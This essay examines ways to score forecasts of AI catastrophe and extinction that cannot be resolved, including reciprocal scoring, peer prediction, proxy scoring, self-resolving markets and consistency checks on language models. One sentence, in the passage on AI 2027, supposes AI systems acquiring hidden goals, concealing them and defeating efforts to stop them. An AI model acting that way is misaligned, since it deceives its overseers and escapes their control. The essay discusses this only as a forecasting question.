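The AI Digest survey came closest to asking about danger when it used the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the level for biological and similar weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.)

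Three linked questions are too little evidence to show that these forecasters were bad at judging risk. The levels also describe what a model could help someone do, so they could rise without anyone being harmed. Epoch AI considers GPT-5.2 to have met the standard for meaningfully helping people with basic training in biology, yet the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial got little measurable benefit from earlier models.

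Economic effects also did not closely follow capability. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, even though models improved much faster than most of them had expected. But AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. Even someone who knew every benchmark score in advance would have had to guess how companies, workers and governments would respond.

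The survey's respondents were unusually worried about AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Those who expected the machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39). One year of good benchmark questions therefore could not show which group was more likely to be right about when the machines would arrive, and it tested respondents' views on extinction even less directly.

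*AI 2027* has the same gap. Its revenue forecast was nearly right, which can be evidence that the scenario is on schedule, but the ending in which AI kills almost everyone depends on whether AI systems acquire goals of their own, conceal them and defeat attempts to stop them.

Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on the real effects of AI, since forecasters had less information about these effects than about benchmarks. To measure harm, a monthly panel could ask how much money is lost to cyberattacks by AI agents acting without human direction, or how many times a developer loses control of a model outside a test. Each question would need an agreed source for the answer, and most do not have one yet.

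## Scoring forecasters against each other when no outcome will come

When a question has no agreed source for its answer, researchers can score forecasts against other people's forecasts. A forecaster can get these scores within days, even on a question about 2100, but the scores measure agreement with people who may be wrong.

### Predicting another group's median

In reciprocal scoring, organizers split forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. They pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If a forecaster says 4% and the other group's median is 1%, the squared error is (0.04 − 0.01)² = 0.0009.

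Karger and colleagues, who proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, reason that people who expect the other group to be careful and well informed will do best by working out the true answer. But lazier strategies can also work. In their example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who switched to a different number on their own would lose the prize. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one player always works hard and believes that hard work leads to the same number.

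Forecasters of AI catastrophe have little reason to believe that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides still gave median forecasts of 0.12% and 20% after working on the question for weeks.

Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Let t be the forecaster's own estimate, m the median they expect from the other group, and f the forecast they report. They lose a(f − t)² for departing from their own view and b(f − m)² for missing the other group's. The best report is the weighted average

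f = (at + bm)/(a + b).

In the model, each forecaster has only one unbiased clue about the truth, so they expect the others to agree with them on average, and their best strategy is to report what they believe. But people who forecast AI risk already know a lot about each other's opinions. Someone who believes 20% and expects the other group to say 1% should report 10.5% if they care equally about stating their own belief and winning the prize, and 1% if they care only about the prize.

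### An experiment with 1,284 people

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity, participants gave a best guess and four other percentiles to show how uncertain they were. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with a different way of winning one of five $100 prizes. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

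The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the control group's average. Lower is better.

| Group | How to win a prize | People | Best guesses | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | Come close to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Come close to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
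| Superforecasters | Come close to the outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on best guesses (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. Ordinary scoring did somewhat better when the researchers counted all five percentiles (p = 0.03). Expecting to be scored by either method evidently made people more careful.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the experiment did not test the method in its pure form. The participants were predicting superforecasters' forecasts, which were tied to reality because the superforecasters were trying to predict the outcomes. In a question about extinction, each group would have only the other group's forecasts to predict.

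The participants also seem to have had little idea what the superforecasters would say. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median forecast was about 75,000. The reciprocal group's was 122,000, no closer than the control group's 117,000. Participants probably gave their own best guess, which is what the method is meant to encourage. They might have behaved differently if the superforecasters' views had been as well known as superforecasters' views on AI are now.

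A second study used the pure form. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, and tried to match the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Nobody can score those estimates against outcomes, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was almost 379,000. Their combined median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. So two teams can agree closely about which policies would save the most lives while their combined forecast badly underestimates deaths.

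In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, though on average they put the difference at only 15%.

### People who predicted others well were less worried

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a variant of reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and, separately, predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only these predictions counted towards the reciprocal score. Participants therefore had no reason to shift their own forecasts towards the group's, but they also received no reward for making those forecasts good.

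Hadshar compares all participants with the fifth who predicted others best.

| AI risk by 2100 | Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The best fifth consisted of 16 superforecasters and only five AI experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, people who predicted others' forecasts well also gave lower estimates for every other source of catastrophe and extinction.

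*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives a theoretical reason to take this seriously. If everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, people with more information can expect better scores for their predictions. But that information may be about other people's opinions rather than about AI. The superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than the experts only because they predicted other superforecasters better. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may simply have known each other's views, since they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

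That can't easily explain why the less worried experts also scored better than other experts. Another possibility is that people assume others think as they do, and the participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried everyone else was. Suppose two people are trying to predict the superforecasters' median, which is 0.38%, and each guesses halfway between that median and their own view. Someone who believes 0.01% guesses 0.195% and misses by about 0.2 percentage points, while someone who believes 20% guesses 10.2% and misses by almost ten. The worried person scores far worse, even though both lean equally toward their own view. If the organizers measured errors as ratios instead, and each person guessed the midpoint on that scale, the two scores would be similar.

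Hadshar also cites evidence that people who are good at predicting others make more accurate short-term forecasts. But when the tournament's first questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate short-term forecasters were no less worried than the rest. Predicting others well is only indirect evidence of forecasting skill, and the direct evidence did not favor the low estimates, so I would give the result little weight, particularly for the experts.

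### Peer prediction

The theory behind these methods is older, and Lehmann reviews more than 25 versions. The simplest is output agreement, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used in a 2004 computer game. Two players see the same picture and score if they type the same label. The game produces useful labels cheaply, but it discourages players from using their expertise. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

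Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, uses the fact that one person's opinion is evidence about another's. Suppose an editor wants honest reviews but can't check which papers are good. Half of all papers are good, and reviewers like 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should think it has a 73% chance of being good, and therefore that a second reviewer has a 66% chance of liking it. A reviewer who dislikes the paper should think the second reviewer has a 41% chance of liking it. The editor converts each review into the matching forecast, 66% or 41%, and scores that forecast with the Brier rule against the second reviewer's verdict.

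If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who likes the paper expects a score of 0.22 for saying so and 0.29 for lying, where lower is better. But if both reviewers praise every paper, each scores (0.66 − 1)² = 0.11 every time, which is better than the 0.23 that honest reviewers average.

People find such strategies quickly. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. This was a hard test for peer prediction, because colluding was easy and honest reporting took no effort. Forecasting extinction does take effort, which a flat fee doesn't encourage.

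### The Bayesian truth serum

The editor in that example needs to know how often reviewers like good and bad papers. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? For someone who gives answer k, the score is

ln(xₖ/gₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ/xⱼ).

Here xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The person's own predictions are pⱼ, and α is a positive weight the organizer chooses. The first part, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares, and its highest value is zero.

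Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. With α = 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| No | ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

The "yes" side scores better although it is the minority. This means only that more researchers think the risk is above 5% than their colleagues expected, not that they are right.

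Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" expects more people to answer "yes" than someone who believes "no" does, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the group's average prediction. The argument requires a large group of honest people who share a prior and would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Lehmann notes that in real data sets, people's priors often differ widely.

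Researchers testing the truth serum have usually just told participants that honesty would pay, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one study, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but only 47% if they had been told that truthful answers earned more. The method helps when people boast, but the bigger problem in forecasting AI extinction is that honest people don't know the answer.

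### Using a crowd's forecast as the outcome

A proxy scoring rule replaces the missing outcome with a number between 0 and 1, usually based on many people's forecasts, and then applies an ordinary rule such as the Brier score. This can save time even when outcomes will arrive. According to the blog post *the forecasting proficiency test*, distinguishing skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions, and the original search for superforecasters took nine months. Lehmann also reports an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) in which proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

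Proxy scoring encourages forecasters to be honest if they expect the proxy to be right on average. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a recommendation to "extremize" the crowd's average, which means moving it away from 50%, because averages tend to be too cautious. The size of that adjustment matters a lot for rare events. For example, squaring the odds, one way to extremize, turns an average of 5% into about 0.3%. Researchers can choose the adjustment for election forecasts by checking past results, but they can't do this for forecasts of human extinction.

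Surrogate scoring rules allow the substitute to be wrong, provided its error rates are known. Let z be a yes-or-no substitute for the true outcome. Let e₀ be the chance that z says yes when the truth is no, and e₁ the chance that it says no when the truth is yes. If S₁ and S₀ are the forecaster's ordinary scores for a yes and a no, the surrogate scores are

if z is yes: [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁)

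if z is no: [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁]/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

A 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. With e₀ = 10% and e₁ = 20%, its surrogate score is −0.024 when z is yes and 0.547 when z is no. If the event happened, z is yes 80% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09, the same as the ordinary score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) proves that rules of this kind are proper, because the errors cancel on average.

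*Replication Markets* (2020) applied surrogate scoring to forecasts about the reliability of scientific claims, but cautions that without the true answers, little can be concluded about whether it found the best experts. Researchers can repeat some studies to estimate the error rates, but they have no comparable way to check how often a panel wrongly predicts human extinction.

### Markets that settle themselves

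Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in a sequence as the substitute for the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 2%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one, and loses money for moving it away. If the previous forecast was q, the new one is p and the final one is r, the payment is

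r ln(p/q) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

A forecaster who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.13 if the market closes at 30% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 5%. If everyone repeats the previous number, nobody earns anything, which removes one temptation to collude.

The last forecaster has seen the most information, so their forecast should be the best available stand-in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. The proof assumes that:

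- participants are rational, don't mind risk, and know this about each other;
- they share a common prior;
- different pieces of evidence always lead to different forecasts;
- each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer;
- nobody's evidence is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

Enough people also have to participate after a forecaster and before the market ends, or the forecaster could profit by misleading the last person. If each later participant has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, then by the paper's formula, 45 of them are enough to keep an earlier forecaster's expected influence on the final forecast within one percentage point. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the formula requires 461 people.

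The assumptions about evidence are hard to accept for human extinction from AI, because today's forecasters mostly rely on the same evidence and arguments, and the outcome partly depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. If hundreds of people each had an independent clue to whether humanity will survive the century, combining the clues would make the answer almost certain, but nobody thinks a large enough survey could do that.

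The disagreement about AI is also evidence against a common prior. The economist Robert Aumann and later researchers showed that rational people with a common prior who keep exchanging their estimates must eventually agree. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration did not come close to agreeing.

### Letting future judges decide

Organizers can also ask what a named person or panel will conclude later, as the tournament did with its question about Nick Bostrom. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asks whether more than half of its own panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and expected it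 in 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters also gave it 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A vote avoids the need for one decisive test, but forecasters then have to predict the voters as well as the technology. Panellists might accept a system that narrowly misses the definition, or reject one that meets it because they have come to expect more. A panel that lasts until 2100 will also have entirely different members by then.

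Future judges have a big advantage over a second group of forecasters today because they will have seen more evidence. They also don't need to wait for the final outcome. An organizer could ask forecasters now what a panel in 2035 will estimate as the risk of extinction by 2100, then score their answers in 2035. If today's forecasters are all overlooking something that becomes obvious by then, they will score poorly. But a forecaster who expects the panel to still be mistaken will score best by predicting the panel's mistaken estimate.

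### Bets on extinction

An ordinary prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as a probability. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone certain of extinction, because nobody will be alive to collect, so its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe. Lehmann compares this to asking an employee to forecast their firm's bankruptcy and promising to pay them afterwards.

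A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if an organizer checks only a random tenth of the questions. That incentive breaks down for extinction forecasts because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened.

In an up-front bet, a sceptic pays a worried person now, and the worried person repays a larger sum later if humanity survives. Suppose the repayment is $100 in 2100, the worried person puts the chance of extinction by then at 20%, and the sceptic puts it at 0.12%. Ignoring interest, the worried person expects to repay $80 and the sceptic expects to receive $99.88. Both should be happy with any up-front payment between those amounts.

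Interest undermines much of this. At 3% a year above inflation, $100 in 2100 is worth about $11 in 2026, so the range shrinks to between $9.00 and $11.20. The bet is in effect a 74-year loan, and a 20% chance of never having to repay it is worth only about 0.3 percentage points of interest a year. A small doubt about whether the borrower's heirs will pay would matter more. Bets work better for people who expect extinction soon, since a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is worth about one percentage point a year.

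The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the risk above 50%. For someone who would otherwise borrow at 3% above inflation, the threshold is about 27%. So we can't infer a precise probability from the terms of a bet, but we can infer that both people are willing to risk something on their views.

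### When everyone makes the same mistake

Most of these methods can't penalize an error that everyone shares, and such an error can be large. On the tournament's question about Olympiad gold, the superforecasters gave the actual result a 2.3% chance. The table compares them with an imaginary participant who said 50%.

| Forecast | Squared error against the experts' 8.6% | Squared error against the outcome |
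|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Scored against the experts, the superforecasters look excellent and the imaginary participant looks foolish. The outcome reversed that ranking.

Karger and colleagues' main safeguard is choosing a reference group with a strong record, so that participants have less reason to expect bias. This helps on subjects where the group has been tested. However, superforecasters' predictions about AI progress were less accurate than the experts'.

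They also suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows the fact can safely use it. But this calculation assumes that the 50 people search independently. If they all read the same sources, a large team may miss the same facts as a small one.

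Forecasters could also predict the answers of several opposing groups. Karger and colleagues mention a proposal to do this with four schools of thought about China. For AI, participants could predict the sceptics' answers and the worried experts' answers separately. Nobody would have to pretend to agree with either group. The scores would show who understood both groups, but not which group was right.

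Perhaps the best defence of reciprocal scoring is that a forecast for 2100 can't be scored against the outcome in time to be useful, so the realistic alternative is no score. The control group in the 2021 experiment had no incentive to be accurate and did worse. Reciprocal scoring can make people work harder and reduce careless errors, even if it doesn't change their shared assumptions.

How much more it can do depends on conditions that AI risk mostly fails to meet:

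| Condition | Methods that need it | Does AI risk meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A common prior | Peer prediction, truth serum, self-resolving markets | No |
| Independent evidence | Self-resolving markets | Mostly not |
| An unbiased substitute, or known error rates | Proxy and surrogate scoring | Nobody can check |
| A reference group skilled at the subject | Reciprocal scoring | Only partly, on short-term questions |
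| Enough participants | Truth serum, self-resolving markets | Yes for the truth serum, doubtful for markets |
| No collusion | All methods that pay for agreement | Yes, if teams are anonymous and separate |

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call these scores a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or predict objective results. They propose pairing every slow question with a prediction of other people's forecasts, so that researchers can later compare the two kinds of score. Researchers could do this with the tournament's questions for 2030. If the people who predicted others best in 2022 also made the best AI forecasts for 2030, their low estimates of extinction risk will deserve more weight than they do now.

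## Testing forecasts for consistency and for how they are revised

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasters with other people, but researchers can also compare a forecaster's numbers with each other. Forecasts on related questions must be consistent, and successive forecasts on one question shouldn't change more than the forecaster's new information justifies. Researchers can check both today, even for a question about 2100.

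### What it costs to break the rules

Four rules matter most for AI risk forecasts:

- The chances of extinction by 2100 and of no extinction by 2100 must add up to 100%.
- Extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100.
- Rewording a question, or asking for the answer in another format, shouldn't change the answer.
- Conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each condition, must average to the unconditional forecast. Conditional trees depend on this rule.

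Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 5% probability and survival 90%, and trades at those prices. A bettor can buy two contracts for 95 cents in total, one paying $1 if humanity goes extinct and the other paying $1 if it survives. The bettor then collects $1 either way, assuming that bets are still paid after extinction. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is safe from Dutch books if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them.

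Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In their example, a model gave a 40% chance that a share price would fall slightly the next day, a 38.3% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.7% chance that it would do one or the other. To be consistent, the last number should equal the sum of the first two, which is 78.3%. Splitting a dollar equally between three bets guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents.

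Replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones always improves their combined score, at least for consistency rules that involve only addition. For the person who said 5% for extinction and 90% for survival, the nearest consistent pair is 7.5% and 92.5%. This change lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.00125, whether or not humanity survives. But if humanity does survive, the squared error of the extinction forecast, which is the one people care about, rises from 0.0025 to 0.0056.

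### Do consistent people forecast better?

Early studies found no reliable link between people's consistency and their accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) argues that those studies were too small and measured inconsistency in a way that let errors in opposite directions cancel. Later studies did find a link. Superforecasters, for example, do better than other forecasters on tests of logical consistency.

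Researchers can use that link by giving consistent people more weight in a group average. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied the idea to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from roughly 16,000 people. Weighting people by signs of credibility, including their consistency, made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate.

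Collins and colleagues' reanalysis suggests why this works. In one of the data sets, from the research behind *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they judged whether the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, was not Armstrong, was Buzz Aldrin, and was either Armstrong or Aldrin. A student who knows the answer gives consistent probabilities without trying, while one who is guessing can easily contradict themselves, so consistency is a sign of knowledge. In another data set, participants had to work out probabilities from given statistics, so following the rules of probability was part of getting the right answer.

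Neither explanation applies well to AI extinction, because nobody knows the answer or can calculate it from agreed statistics. Collins and colleagues also found that consistency on one task was a poor guide to accuracy on another, and that weighting consistent people very heavily sometimes made the average worse. The method also works less well when the questions make consistency too easy. A forecaster who sees the questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100 on one page can put the numbers in the right order without thinking about AI.

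### Do consistent language models forecast better?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question in many separate sessions, so it can't see its earlier answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested two OpenAI models this way on events that had not yet happened. The table shows how often the models broke each rule badly (by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

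| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals and records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the bad violations. GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on the simple rules, but hardly better on the rule for conditional forecasts.

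*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistency goes with accuracy. It ran ten consistency checks on a range of models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. It used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. A correlation of 1 between the two measures would mean that the more a model broke a rule, the worse its forecasts were.

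| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional forecasts average to the unconditional one | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The models' error rates on MMLU, the multiple-choice test from the tournament, also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, which makes the combined result less encouraging. Better models are both more consistent and more accurate, so much of the link between consistency and accuracy may reflect general ability. The rule behind conditional trees was also among the least informative. Under a second measure of inconsistency, its correlation was 0.77 on the website questions but only 0.06 on the news questions.

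Paleka and colleagues then made a small model, GPT-4o mini, more consistent by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to fit together. It became more consistent on the rules they targeted, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. They point out that a model that answered 50% to everything would pass several checks, including the one on opposites. It would fail the check at the top of the table, because 50% × 50% is 25%. That may be why that check is more informative.

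Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link in September 2026. They asked 15 models about next-day share returns, and the ranking by consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking by accuracy. The models differed far more in consistency than in accuracy, with guaranteed profits varying about a hundredfold and Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data. Consistency also depended heavily on the prompt. Irrelevant details could make GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15, ten times less consistent, and even a news headline about the company made it less consistent.

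The link between consistency and accuracy could weaken as developers train models to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that several groups are already doing this with some success. A model trained on such checks can pass them without knowing more about the world. Paleka and colleagues have written 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will test the link over a few years, but no one has tested it over decades.

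### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

The most dramatic inconsistency in this field came from people. Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking them for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

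| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government that based its spending on such a survey could justify an enormous programme or almost nothing, depending on how the survey laid out the question.

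The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "1%" because it is the smallest percentage people commonly use. After reading the examples about lightning and presidents, the same person may give odds of one in millions. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking some people for percentages with the same examples, and others for odds with more ordinary examples, such as the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash.

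Neither format seems to have measured a probability that people already had in mind, so we can't conclude that the lower numbers are the true ones. However, people's view of AI's share of the danger barely changed between formats. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in one format and 50% in the other. Similarly, the nuclear engineers trusted their ranking of dangerous events more than their estimate of the overall accident rate.

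The format probably matters less to experts and superforecasters, but nobody has published the same experiment on them. Some of them also had trouble with tiny probabilities. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of 163 tournament forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. A forecast of zero passes every consistency check, but a forecaster who follows the rules of probability can never raise it, whatever the evidence. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the tournament's organizers listed better ways of asking about low probabilities as one of five topics for further research.

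### How far a sound forecast should move

Forecasters also have to be consistent over time. Someone who says 10% today but expects to say 15% next year should say 15% now, because they already have a reason to. A sound forecaster's estimate can still rise or fall a great deal, but given what the forecaster already knows, the possible changes should average zero.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this to test language models by checking whether a model's initial forecast predicts how it will change after more reasoning. If high forecasts tend to go up and low ones down, the model is reinforcing its initial view instead of learning from the added reasoning.

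Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a test of how far forecasts should move. Let p be today's forecast and p′ the next one. Measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If p′ averages p, then

average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

and

p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′) = average of p′² − p².

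The right-hand sides are the same, so the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

A forecast that two coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a total squared movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

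Suppose a forecaster's estimate of AI extinction goes 10%, 25%, 10%, 25%, 10% over a few years. Each change is 15 percentage points, so the movement is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen, even though the forecaster's estimate has already moved as much as someone starting at 10% should expect by the time the question resolves.

### Why one path proves little

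A sound forecaster could produce that record, even though it looks bad. A forecaster at 10% can move to 25% with a probability of up to 40%, if the alternative is dropping to zero. A forecaster at 25% can return to 10% with a probability of up to five-sixths, if the alternative is rising to 100%. The whole path could therefore occur with a probability of up to 0.4 × 5/6 × 0.4 × 5/6, or one in nine. Augenblick and Rabin give a general limit for single paths that holds for any kind of news, but it is so conservative that a forecaster starting at 10% would need more than 70 swings of this size to exceed it.

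A single rise is even less informative, because the squared movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty whenever a forecast below 50% goes up. Going from 1% to 5% after a warning sign looks like an overreaction by this measure, however good the reason. The test is fair only when it also includes the forecasters and questions for which no warning sign appeared.

This test can be very informative when there are enough paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Among people who forecast often, those with more excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have more in the second half too (the correlation was 0.71). Prices on a large sports-betting exchange moved only about 5% too much.

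A forecast can move too much because the forecaster overreacts to news, forgets what they knew before, or gives slightly different answers each time. It can move too little because they ignore news or explain it away. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. These faults can cancel out, so someone who adjusts their forecast after every product launch but barely reacts to a real breakthrough could have about the right total movement.

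As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the average. Resolved questions whose forecasts start at 10% contribute about 0.09 each, so reaching 3 takes 34 questions. It takes about 800 if the forecasts start at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction.

Extinction also distorts the test. Suppose a sound forecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 10%, spread evenly over the years, and gets no other news. The forecast falls slightly each year that humanity survives and reaches zero by 2100, with a total movement of about 0.0001 against a fall in uncertainty of 0.09. Nearly all the expected movement comes from the cases where the catastrophe happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. Survivors checking the record would therefore wrongly conclude that the forecaster had moved too little.

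### The same question nine months later

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute reports the average expected level among panelists who answered both times.

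| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

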